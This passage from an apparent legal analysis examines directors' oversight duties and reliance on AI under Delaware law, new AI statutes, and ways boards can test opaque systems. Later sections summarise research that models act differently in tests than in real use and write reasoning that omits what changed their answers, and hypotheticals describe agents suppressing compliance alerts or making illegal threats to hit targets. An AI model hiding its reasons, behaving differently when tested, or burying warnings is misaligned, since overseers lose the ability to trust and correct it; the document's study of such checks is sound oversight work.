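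The directors might instead suspect what the agent is doing and tell managers not to show them the transcripts. That would also be bad faith, but it would be hard to prove unless someone wrote the instruction down, because the board's minutes would look much like those of a board that never thought to ask.

Strine asked only that directors act in good faith to make sure the company "tries to comply with its legal duties". As in the UPS case, a tiny proportion of violations would not by itself suggest bad faith. The important question is whether the company is trying to eliminate the threats or relying on the money they bring in. Directors can check by having the agent tested with a lower target. If both the illegal threats and the extra profit disappear, the directors know that the threats were producing the extra profit.

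### The suits against Adobe and Microsoft

Shareholders of Adobe and Microsoft sued over AI training data a few months before shareholders of Apple and Alphabet did. On 24 April 2026 an Adobe shareholder filed a derivative suit in federal court in California against fourteen current and former directors and officers. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, the complaint alleges that Adobe trained its SlimLM language models on Books3, a dataset containing hundreds of thousands of pirated books. It accuses executives of choosing to ask for forgiveness rather than approval, and calls this "bad faith and a violation of positive law".

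A Microsoft shareholder sued fourteen of its directors and officers on 30 June in a federal court in Washington state. According to The D&O Diary, this complaint also alleges knowing copyright infringement, and alleges that the board received regular reports and approved the key decisions on AI strategy. The complaint further alleges that the defendants hid problems with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, including its branding and capacity. Poor branding is a business risk, but misleading shareholders about it could be illegal.

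Neither court had ruled on these allegations when The D&O Diary described the suits. According to the blog, the defendants in the Adobe suit would probably seek dismissal under the demand rule and the business judgment rule.

The copyright claims at least concern legal risk rather than business risk. To succeed, the shareholders will need facts showing that the directors themselves, not just the engineers, knew what was in a dataset. The directors must also have known that using it was illegal. AI companies commonly argue that copyright law permits training as fair use. If lawyers advised a board that this was probably right, the board could say, as Caremark's directors did about their contracts with doctors, that experts had considered the practice lawful but open to challenge. That defence would be weaker if the advice covered training but not the use of pirated copies.

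Adobe and Alphabet are Delaware companies, but Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, so Washington law governs its directors' duties. A ruling in the Microsoft case might still interest Delaware judges, but it would not be a decision on Delaware law.

### New laws for AI

SolarWinds's shareholders lost partly because they could not point to a law the company had broken. Legislators have begun to pass such laws for AI, mainly for frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the American laws. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) cover the main recent changes in the European Union.

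| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
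| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, with EU enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Developers must manage risks and keep records, and companies using the systems must monitor them and provide human oversight |

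Laws like SB 53 can make an unwise decision illegal. Suppose a frontier developer's directors learn of a critical safety incident and decide to keep quiet until after a product launch. Without a reporting law, that might only be a bad business decision. Under SB 53, the company has 15 days to report the incident, and directors who knowingly let the deadline pass are choosing to break the law.

A company can report an incident within 72 hours only if someone notices it and passes the news on. Reporting duties are probably central enough to a frontier developer that its board should have its own way of hearing about incidents. However, a late report does not prove bad faith, even if it leads to a fine. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever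 is higher.

Most companies that use AI are not frontier developers, and the three American laws will not apply to them. The EU's high-risk rules will cover some, such as employers that use AI to choose whom to hire, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed those rules. The older laws on medicines and insurance are still the most likely to support an oversight claim at the online pharmacy or the insurer.

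### Voluntary promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is different because it is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), which says the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

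If one of these companies failed to hire an auditor in time, it would break a promise to the government but not necessarily a law. For an oversight claim, the accord is much like the stock exchange's guide in the SolarWinds case. The company's directors could decide that the audit was not worth the money, and a court would probably treat that as a business decision.

Breaking a voluntary promise can still lead to a legal violation. If a company stopped having auditors check its systems but kept telling customers or investors that they did, it might be breaking consumer protection or securities law. Some promises are also enforceable. SB 53 lets California penalise a large frontier developer that does not follow its own published safety framework, which makes the commitments in it binding. Walmart likewise chose to sign its 2011 settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration, but had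 to comply once it had signed.

Keeping the promise can also increase what directors know. If an auditor hired under the accord told the board that the company's AI agents were breaking the law, the directors would have a warning about a legal risk, even though no law required the audit.

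## Reliance and delegation: when a board may defer to AI

Directors cannot check most of what they hear, so Delaware law lets them rely on other people's reports, within limits. Boards that get their information from AI will want the same protection. According to Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), every case about this protection so far has involved information that humans gathered and produced, so how it applies to AI is unsettled.

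### What section 141(e) protects

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on:

1. the company's records;
2. information, opinions, reports or statements that officers, employees or board committees present to the company; and
3. the same kinds of material from any other person, if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

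Two conditions apply when directors rely on outside experts but not when they rely on officers or employees. Directors can rely on a chief financial officer's report that the company has paid its taxes unless they have reason to doubt her. To rely on the same report from an outside adviser, they must also reasonably believe that tax is the adviser's field, and someone must have chosen the adviser carefully.

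The statute protects only directors, so an executive who relies on a bad report needs another defence. The lawyer Thomas Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that the Court of Chancery has read the statute too narrowly, as protecting only directors who have no personal interest in the matter and are defending a duty of care claim.

In an oversight case, section 141(e) overlaps with the bad-faith standard. Mojica imagines that Caremark's board had an AI system for detecting illegal kickbacks that caught only 40% of them. Directors who honestly believed the system worked would probably escape liability even without section 141(e), because they did not consciously disregard a duty. The section could not protect directors who knew the figure and did nothing, because they were not relying on the system in good faith.

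If a court ruled that section 141(e) does not cover AI, directors would lose a useful defence, but they would not automatically be liable for relying on AI. The loss would matter most at a company whose charter has no exculpation clause, where directors can owe damages for carelessness alone.

### Trans Union: a report nobody had checked

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman of Trans Union, asked its board to sell the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at $38. He spoke for twenty minutes about an agreement he had not read. The directors had no documents and had not known beforehand what the meeting was about, but they approved the sale within two hours.

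Van Gorkom had based the $55 price on what a buyer could afford to borrow against the company's cash flow, not on what the company was worth. The chief financial officer told the board that $55 was at the bottom of a fair range. No director asked him why or asked to see his figures.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors argued that they had relied on their officers' reports. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither Van Gorkom nor the finance chief had given a "report" in the statute's sense, because Van Gorkom did not know what was in the agreement and the finance chief's study was not a valuation. A report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". In such a rushed meeting the directors had to ask questions, and the answers would have shown them how little basis there was for the price. The court found them grossly negligent.

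Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for breaching the duty of care. The legislature responded by allowing exculpation clauses, and according to the casebook, a court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today.

The point about reports is still good law and applies well to AI. An executive who reads out an AI system's conclusion without knowing what data it used or whether anyone has tested it is in much the same position as Van Gorkom.

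### Disney: six ways to defeat reliance

The Delaware Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2000, at an earlier stage of the litigation over Michael Ovitz's contract with Disney. The board had taken advice from Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay. Crystal and the directors apparently had the numbers to calculate what Ovitz would receive if Disney fired him early without fault on his part, but none of them did, and Crystal later said he wished someone had.

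In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner*, the judges presumed that the directors had relied on Crystal properly, and held that his regrets did not rebut the presumption. They dismissed the complaint but let the shareholders try again. They also gave examples of what a shareholder could allege to defeat reliance on an expert in a duty of care case:

1. The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
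2. They did not rely in good faith.
3. They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
4. The company did not select the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame.
5. The board overlooked something so obvious that it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said or left out.
6. The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

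The fifth ground could be a powerful argument against a board that relies on AI. If a bank's system reports how many payments it flagged but never estimates how many it missed, the gap is fairly obvious, and directors should notice it without an expert's help. But this ground establishes only gross negligence, and an exculpation clause protects directors from damages for that. To recover damages, the shareholder would usually need the second ground, and facts suggesting that the directors knew the reports were unreliable.

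### Is an AI output a record or a person's opinion?

The case for letting boards rely on AI as they rely on an expert is that directors may rely on company records and on experts, and an AI system's output is one or the other. Directors should therefore be protected if they trust the system in good faith and the company chose it carefully.

Some AI outputs are probably company records. If an insurer's system logs that it denied 412 claims on Tuesday, the log is a record of what happened, like a ledger, and nothing in section 141(e) requires a human to have written it. Mojica concludes that AI does not fit neatly into any of the statute's categories, but she discusses only officers, employees, committees and experts, not records.

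The system's statement that all 412 denials were lawful is different, because it is a judgment. If any document saved in the company's files counted as a record, directors could rely on a consultant's report even if the company had not chosen the consultant carefully, and the statute's conditions on experts would be pointless. A court would therefore probably treat forecasts and legal conclusions as opinions, which must come from a person.

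Directors must be natural persons, but section 141(e) refers only to a "person", which presumably allows boards to rely on accounting firms and investment banks as well as individuals. It is hard to read the word as covering software, which is neither a human being nor a company. A law firm's article on Mondaq takes this view, as does Mojica, who adds that AI has no professional credentials and that nobody can punish it for misconduct. California's equivalent statute also lists the persons on whom directors may rely, and a post in the National Law Review questions whether AI is among them.

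The contrary argument is that directors consult experts because experts know more, and an AI system may know more than any expert. The law professor Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, sets out three ways to think about AI. It could be a technical tool like a spreadsheet, in which case the board makes the decision and only has to use a decent tool properly. It could be like an officer or an outside expert, or it could be unlike either, which is her own view.

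Langenbucher reasons that the law expects directors to be able to question an expert. A director who suspects that a forecast rests on unsuitable data can ask a human analyst whether better data would change it. She may not be able to get that answer from an opaque system. A system that lists the factors it used and their weights will not help much if those factors look convincing and the mistake is elsewhere.

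Language models have improved a great deal since she wrote, and many will now answer a director's questions at length. These answers help only if they accurately describe how the model reached its result, and directors cannot assume that they do.

German law expects more of directors than Delaware law does. Langenbucher describes a case in which a company's executives relied on a law firm for the structure of a share issue that courts later found illegal. The German court rejected that reliance as a defence. Directors in Germany must check that an expert's opinion is plausible, given what they know of the business. Delaware also bars blind reliance, but a director there does not have to test every report against her own experience, as long as she does not ignore an obvious reason to doubt one.

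### Who is the expert?

If the AI system itself is not a person, the directors need to find a person whose statement they relied on.

Directors may be able to rely on the vendor for how the system works in general, such as a report that it caught 96% of test cases, since a software company is a legal person and knows its product. But the vendor usually does not know whether a particular bank reported the payments it should have reported last month. Many vendors also accept very little responsibility for mistakes. In a guest post on The D&O Diary, Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, cites a market analysis which found that 88% of AI vendors limit their liability to the monthly subscription fee.

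The officer who presents the AI's output is a better candidate for reliance. Section 141(e) covers officers' statements without requiring the company to prove their expertise, so a board can rely on a head of compliance who uses AI to prepare her report. The Mondaq article recommends that directors rely on the people who use and check the AI, and that those people remain accountable for what they tell the board. Mojica asks whether directors are protected when their expert has relied on AI. The Trans Union case suggests that they are if the expert understands the output well enough to answer questions about it, but may not be if the expert only passes it on.

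At some companies, the AI system will send its conclusions straight to the directors without an officer adopting them or a vendor checking them. Section 141(e) would then probably protect only the directors' reliance on the records in the report. They would still have the business judgment rule and the exculpation clause.

Langenbucher cites studies suggesting that people working with AI sometimes make worse decisions than the AI would make alone. A head of compliance who stands between the system and the board could therefore make the company less law-abiding by overruling a good system. The best argument for requiring her anyway is that she can be held responsible, since directors can question her and the company can sue her if she acts in bad faith.

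When a board may defer to AI should depend on the decision. Langenbucher suggests that judges look at how far the matter is a business judgment and how much of it the board has handed over. A drug company that follows an AI system's suggestion for a new antibiotic is taking an ordinary commercial risk. But a lender that lets an AI system decide whether its loans are discriminatory has handed over a legal question, and its board should want a person to be accountable for the result. Directors can also be too cautious. AI often predicts better than older statistical methods, so a board that refuses to use it may be ignoring good information.

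### A system that changes after the company buys it

Disney got its advice from the man it had chosen, Graef Crystal, but a company that chooses an AI system may end up relying on a different one. It may test version 3 in January, buy it in February and find in May that the vendor has replaced it with version 4. Even if the vendor changes nothing, the system may drift.

The statute can be read to require care in selection only once. It refers to a person who "has been selected", which suggests a past event, and a company that hires an accounting firm does not have to choose it again whenever a partner retires. On this reading, the board deals with later changes through monitoring.

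On a stricter reading, every major update is a new choice. This makes sense if version 4 works very differently, because the January tests covered a system the company no longer uses. But vendors update some products every few weeks, and no board could approve each version.

Matera takes a middle position, arguing that reliance must be "systematic, informed, and periodically reassessed". In his view, a board that adopts a system for a critical risk and never reconsiders whether to trust it may get little protection from section 141(e). No Delaware court has held this about AI. But the statute requires good faith at the time the directors rely, so the risk exists however a court reads "selected". Directors who know that the vendor replaced the system in May cannot honestly rely in June on tests of the old one. They could avoid this problem if the contract required notice of major changes and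 someone repeated the tests before the new version was used for important work.

### McDonald's: officers must report upwards

Directors can rely on officers partly because officers have duties of their own. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, the law firm Morris James notes, but the court did not discuss oversight.

That question came up in a suit against the global head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had harassed employees himself. Workers twice filed coordinated complaints with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, followed the first time by a walkout in thirty cities and the second time by a one-day strike in ten. His department allegedly ignored complaints, and he did not report the problem to the board.

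In January 2023 Laster, the judge in the Walmart litigation, refused to dismiss the claim in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. He held that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring them the information they need in their own areas, so they can pass it on to the directors. When they see a red flag, they must deal with it or report it upwards. Like directors, they are liable only if they act in bad faith.

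An officer's duty is narrower than a director's because it mostly covers the officer's own area. Laster's exception, quoted in Manatt's *Storming The Arches*, is that a "particularly egregious red flag" might require an officer to speak up about someone else's area. A finance chief who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking food-safety law cannot dismiss it as another department's problem.

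Under the ruling, a board can also be protected when it relies on a bad officer. The directors could rely in good faith on the head of human resources even if he was failing at oversight, as long as they had no reason to know it.

### Teligent and eXp: officers who kept things from the board

The claims that McCormick allowed against two Teligent officers did not have to pass the demand rule because the bankrupt company itself was suing. In January 2026, she also let a derivative suit proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, which owns a real estate brokerage. The complaint describes druggings and sexual assaults at company events. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026), the shareholders allege that the chief executive hid credible reports of assault from the board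 and kept accused salespeople because they brought in a lot of revenue.

McCormick thought these allegations, if true, would support an inference that he had put his own financial interests ahead of the company's legal obligations. That would be a more active kind of disloyalty than failing to monitor. She also allowed claims that fiduciaries had failed to respond in good faith to red flags. Nobody has yet proved any of this. The D&O Diary reports that another Chancery ruling, in late 2025, rejected a claim of this type, and suggests that McCormick wrote her opinion with an appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court in mind.

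### When an AI agent replaces an officer

A board may delegate most work to AI agents as well as to people. In 2014 a venture capital firm claimed to have given a program called Vital a non-voting seat on its board. An article in Business Law Today uses the example to warn boards against delegating their essential functions and relying solely on AI. Under the Delaware Code, only directors can sit on a board committee, so an AI agent cannot join the audit committee. Even a committee of directors cannot recommend a merger to shareholders, so the board cannot leave that to software.

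Officers' work is much easier to hand over. Suppose an insurer replaces its head of compliance with an AI agent that reads every complaint, checks it against the law and reports problems to the board. The agent may be faster and more thorough than the person it replaced, but it owes the company no fiduciary duty, and nobody can sue it. If it fails to report a serious problem as instructed, that is a malfunction rather than a breach of duty.

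A fair objection is that a legal duty did not make people speak up at McDonald's, Teligent or eXp, if the allegations are true. The chief executive of eXp allegedly hid reports to protect the company's growth story and his own pay. An AI agent has no shares to protect and no fear of being fired, so a well-designed one might report bad news more reliably than an ambitious executive.

But an agent with a revenue target might also rank complaints about the best salespeople as unimportant. Whichever is more reliable, replacing the human with an agent removes an officer who could lose her job or her savings for hiding a violation, or who would have to explain under oath why the board never heard about it. The directors also lose an officer whose statements they could rely on.

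It is not clear who would take over the duty. The vendor might be liable for some failures. Meson describes a federal case in California in which job applicants are suing Workday, a software company, under discrimination law, on the theory that its screening software made it an agent of the employers who used it. But that claim does not make the vendor a fiduciary who must report to the customer's board.

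The duty to report violations might pass to another officer, but under the McDonald's ruling that depends on whose area it falls in. The insurer's head of technology may think she is responsible only for keeping the agent running, while its chief lawyer may think that compliance now belongs to technology. Each could honestly say that reporting violations was the other's job, and an honest misunderstanding is not bad faith. The chief executive is responsible for the whole company, but may know little about either area.

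The board can close this gap by passing a resolution, since the Delaware Code lets it set officers' duties that way. It might make the chief lawyer responsible for everything the compliance agent does, including what it reports and fails to report. She would then owe the duty that the head of compliance used to owe, and holding the title would not be enough to meet it. Meson argues that a compliance chief must check that a monitoring programme works, not just certify that it exists. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera similarly writes that officers must make sure credible warnings reach the people above them, but do not have to guarantee how an AI system performs.

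### One executive and 300 agents

The online pharmacy described earlier has five directors and hardly any staff. Suppose its chief executive is the only human manager, and 300 AI agents do the rest of the work. The Delaware Code lets one person hold any number of offices. She can therefore also be the finance chief, the chief lawyer and the head of compliance, so that on paper a named human is responsible for everything.

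If each agent sends her two alerts a day and she spends two minutes on each, she needs twenty hours a day to read them. She therefore has another agent choose the thirty most important. For six months it leaves out alerts about opioids sent to patients without valid prescriptions. She believes the pharmacy is complying with the law and tells the board so every quarter, and the pharmacy then loses its licence.

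The chief executive will probably not be liable for an oversight failure, because she made an honest effort. The directors will argue that they relied on an officer's statement, as section 141(e) allows. The agents cannot be liable. Quite possibly, nobody would owe the company anything, even though no human ever checked the prescriptions.

A shareholder's best argument would be that the directors knew how many agents she supervised. They could rely on an officer's inadequate oversight only if they had no reason to know it was inadequate, and the number of agents was such a reason. Her quarterly statement was also a little like Van Gorkom's speech, since she was vouching for something she had not examined. Even so, a judge might well find only gross negligence. To show bad faith, the shareholder would need evidence that the directors realised nobody was checking the prescriptions and did nothing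 about it.

Any director could have exposed the problem by asking the chief executive how she knew the pharmacy was complying. If she had replied that the agents told her so, the directors would have had to decide whether that was good enough. They might have hired a pharmacist to check a sample of opioid prescriptions and report directly to them. This would also have protected the company if the chief executive had something to hide, because the board would not have depended on her for all its information.

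The arrangement is risky for her as well. Every red flag is in her area, and section 141(e) protects her only in her role as a director, if she is one. If she resigned, the pharmacy could keep trading, because under the Delaware Code a failure to elect officers does not dissolve a company "or otherwise affect" it. Until the board replaced her, the five directors would be the only people who owed the company fiduciary duties, and there would be no officer with a duty to inform them.

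### A director who reads only the AI summary

An insurance company sends its directors 700 pages before each meeting. One director gives them to an AI tool and reads only the four-page summary. On page 412, the head of compliance reports that a regulator has accused the company of denying valid claims, but the summary mentions only "routine regulatory correspondence".

The full papers are officers' reports, so section 141(e) would protect her if she relied on them. But she relied on the summary, and a shareholder could use the first ground in *Brehm* to argue that she did not actually rely on the officers. The statute covers opinions and reports "presented to the corporation", and nobody presented her private summary to the company. She would be better placed if the company secretary had prepared the summary with AI, checked it against the papers and sent it to the whole board, because it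 would then be an officer's or employee's report.

In a red-flag claim, the shareholder has to show that the warning reached the director. At the start of a suit, a judge would probably infer that she knew what was in the papers the company sent her. She could reply that she had read only the summary and did not know about the warning. That might defeat the red-flag claim, but she would be admitting that she did not read a compliance report addressed to her.

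A director who fails to read one compliance report is careless, but one who decides never to open them is closer to consciously failing to monitor. Her best defence would be that she sincerely thought the AI summaries were good enough. That defence would be fairly convincing if she had compared a few summaries with the full papers, and much less so if a colleague had already warned her that the tool missed things.

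Directors have good reasons to use these tools, since few people can read 700 pages closely and managers can bury bad news in a long document. The law firm Fenwick suggests in *AI in the Boardroom* that AI could make boards less dependent on management, but it wants boards to set rules on which tools directors may use, what data they may share and how long the tools keep it. A director could ask the tool to list every letter from a regulator with page numbers, then read those pages herself. This is much safer than asking for a summary, because she will see the original wording of whatever the tool finds.

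AI can find only what is in the material it searches. Teligent's managers left the FDA inspection out of the slides, so no summary of the slides would have revealed it. A tool with access to the FDA's own letters might have found it.

The risk is greater if the whole board uses the same summary. One of twelve directors skimming all 700 pages may notice page 412, but they will all miss it if they read only the same four-page summary. And if an AI agent also wrote the compliance report, it is possible that no human at the company has read the regulator's accusation.

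## What a board can learn about a system it cannot inspect

If nobody at a company has read a regulator's accusation, the directors need another way to find out whether the AI handling their reports is working. They usually can't do this by looking inside it. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell which inputs decided a "black box" system's outcome, which complicates both routine monitoring and investigating incidents. But Matera writes that Delaware law does not expect directors to master machine-learning models. Directors can learn a good deal about what a system does without knowing why it does it, although every method has gaps.

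### Why a system may be opaque

Suppose an insurer's directors ask why its AI system denied a particular claim, and nobody at the company can tell them. How the directors should respond depends on why nobody can explain the denial.

The insurer may be unable to inspect the system because the vendor, which knows how it works, treats the code and training data as trade secrets. The insurer can often solve this by negotiating, for example, the right to run its own tests or to have an outside expert examine the product in confidence.

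The system may instead be too complicated. Programmers may have written 40,000 rules over ten years, each readable, without anyone understanding how they all interact. An expert with enough time could still trace the denial from rule to rule.

Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers are good, rather than by writing its rules. Even an engineer who can see every number cannot say exactly why the model denied a claim. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside these models, but not enough to fully explain a decision, so a board cannot get a full explanation by negotiating a better contract or hiring a better expert.

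A product can be secret, complicated and unreadable all at once, and a vendor may be tempted to present what it is withholding as something nobody can know. The vendor surely knows when it last changed the model, what data it tested it on and how often the model was wrong, even if nobody can fully explain the model.

### Employees are opaque too

Boards have never been able to see what their employees are thinking either. Allis-Chalmers' directors could not tell which managers were fixing prices. A claims handler who denies a claim because she dislikes the customer's surname will give some other reason. Companies deal with this by checking people's work, dividing up duties and following up complaints, and they can do the same with AI.

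An insurer's 200 claims handlers will make somewhat different mistakes, and if managers tell all of them to deny valid claims, one may well go to the regulator. If a single model handles every claim, it can make the same mistake in every office, and there may be no employee who sees enough of the work to object.

Human mistakes are also easier for people to predict than an AI system's. A claims handler who copes well with difficult claims will usually manage simple ones, but an AI system may fail on them, so its good record on one type of claim is weaker evidence about another than a person's would be.

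AI is easier to investigate than a human employee in one respect. To check whether a model treats customers from one town unfairly, a tester can give it the same claim twice with only the address changed, and can repeat this thousands of times before the model handles any real claims. This wouldn't work on a human claims handler, because she would remember the first claim. If someone has kept the old version of the model, the tester can also rerun it after a disaster, when witnesses' memories have faded. A company that rents its AI should therefore find out whether the vendor keeps old versions.

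### What 3,000 clean decisions prove

The most direct way to learn about a system is to check its decisions. The online pharmacy, whose AI agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, could hire a pharmacist to check a random sample of those tasks. Suppose she checks 3,000 and finds no violations of the law.

If the agents were in fact breaking the law in 0.1% of tasks, each task would have a 99.9% chance of being lawful. The chance that all 3,000 were lawful would be:

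0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 0.1% of a system's decisions were violations, a random sample of 3,000 decisions would be free of violations only about one time in twenty, and less often if the true rate were higher. A clean sample of that size therefore supports 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of decisions in a clean sample. A single violation in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

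At this pharmacy, a rate of 0.1% means ten violations a day, or 3,650 a year. To bring the limit down to one a day, the pharmacist would have to check 30,000 decisions and find no violations. At five minutes each, that would take her 2,500 hours.

She can learn far more from the same amount of work by choosing which tasks to check. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 daily tasks are opioid prescriptions, and illegal ones could lose the pharmacy its licence. A random sample of 3,000 tasks would include only about 60 opioid prescriptions. If all 60 were clean, she could conclude only that the error rate for opioids is below about 5%, which is again ten a day. If she checks 3,000 opioid prescriptions instead and finds nothing wrong, the limit falls to one illegal prescription every five days.

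The arithmetic works only if the sample is random, so neither the agents nor a manager with a bonus at stake should pick it. The pharmacist also has to be able to recognise a violation. The result applies only to the version of the system she checked.

### When violations are rare or hidden

Sampling is less useful for a bank looking for money laundering. Suppose its system lets 10 million payments through unflagged in a quarter, and 2,500 of them are suspicious. An investigator who examines 3,000 of the unflagged payments has a 47% chance of finding none of the 2,500. In that case, the board would hear that the sample was clean and might easily conclude that the system was working.

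The bank can learn more by inventing 1,000 suspicious payments and running them through the system. If the system misses 400, the board can estimate its miss rate at 40%. That estimate is reliable only if the invented payments resemble real ones, and the bank's staff cannot include a criminal scheme they have never thought of.

For some decisions, the company never learns the right answer. A lender can see which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects good applicants from one neighbourhood, the repayment figures will still look excellent.

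### Tests and real use

When the pharmacist checks staged tests rather than real prescriptions, her result applies to real ones only if the agents behave the same way in both. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked for such differences at OpenAI, in long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

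A company that relied on those tests would have thought its agents less safe than they were, which is the safer mistake. But tests of another model or another kind of work could make agents look safer than they are. Some models also show signs of recognising tests. A board should therefore be wary of treating a vendor's test score as the error rate to expect in use.

Sampling real decisions after the agents have made them largely avoids this problem, but by then some customers may have received the wrong medicine. The pharmacy could start with 1% of its orders and have a person approve each one before it ships.

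### What bank supervisors advise

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and their supervisors have published some of the most detailed advice on checking them. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance usually known as SR 11-7. It dealt with model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who know enough to find a model's faults and can get them fixed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017. In 2021 the agencies added a statement on models used to detect money laundering.

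Neither the 2011 guidance nor the 2021 statement is still in force. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced both with new guidance, SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out. It keeps the idea of effective challenge and describes validation, the testing of whether a model does what the bank relies on it to do, as having three parts:

1. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
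2. They compare its outputs with what actually happened.
3. The bank keeps monitoring the model as its customers, products and markets change.

When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that validators might compare the model with others or use tools that help people interpret its outputs. They also expect banks to validate vendors' models, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. A bank can still compare such a model's outputs with the facts, and it can do the validation itself or pay outsiders to do it.

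According to the Federal Reserve, people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. Standing is easy to overlook. An analyst may find that a payment-screening model misses four in ten suspicious payments, but if she reports to the executive who bought it and cannot delay its launch, the bank may launch it anyway. Directors can ask who has the power to stop a launch and whether that person has ever done so.

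Validation usually comes before a bank first uses a model. If an urgent need leads the bank to use the model before validation, the agencies suggest that the bank tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring or limits on the model's use.

The third part, monitoring, can reveal problems that no single test would. Matera lists alert rates that stay stable without explanation among the signs that a monitoring system is failing. If a bank doubles its business and its system still flags about 8,000 payments every quarter, someone may have set it to produce only as many alerts as the investigators can handle.

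### How far the guidance reaches

The new guidance is detailed but has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. For an oversight claim, the guidance itself is probably much like the stock exchange guide in the SolarWinds case, though the bank must still look for money laundering.

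The guidance is supervisors' most detailed advice, but a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that scores payments for risk, but not a language model that reads the scores and writes the board's report. For now, the agencies leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems, which are the hardest to interpret. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

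Its principles are still useful outside banking. One is that a company should consider its models together as well as individually, because they may share data, assumptions or methods. Many banks keep an inventory of their models, and the pharmacy could start with one that shows which of its agents run on the same model.

### Outside audits

The pharmacy has one human manager and no staff to carry out an independent validation, so it would have to pay outsiders to do it. The law will soon require some frontier developers to have a yearly audit, but any board can order one.

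An outside auditor doesn't depend on the head of compliance for promotion, and may have seen the same product fail at another company. But an "audit" can mean testing 3,000 real decisions, or only confirming that the company has a written AI policy and that someone signed it. The second kind doesn't show whether the agents are dispensing opioids lawfully, though a hurried director might think it does.

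Directors can find out what kind of audit they are getting by asking which version of the system the auditor tested, who picked the sample, and whether the auditor produced the results or copied them from the vendor. They should also ask what the auditor wanted to see but could not.

### Whether a model's explanations match its reasons

A director could ask the AI why it denied a claim. Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and this reasoning often reads like a careful employee's notes. If directors could trust it, it would solve much of the problem of overseeing a system they cannot inspect.

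In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models mention in their written reasoning what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

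Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current models. A quiz with hints is also very unlike an insurance claim. But the experiment shows that a model can write plausible reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

The insurer can check its system's explanations by changing the facts in a claim and running it again. Suppose the system's explanation for denying 500 claims is that the customers reported their losses late, but a director suspects the real reason was a note reading "frequent complainer." A tester removes only that note from all 500 files and reruns them. She also reruns the original files, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. If the system approves 4 of the original claims and 60 of the claims without the note, the note clearly affected its decisions, even though its explanations cited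 only late reporting.

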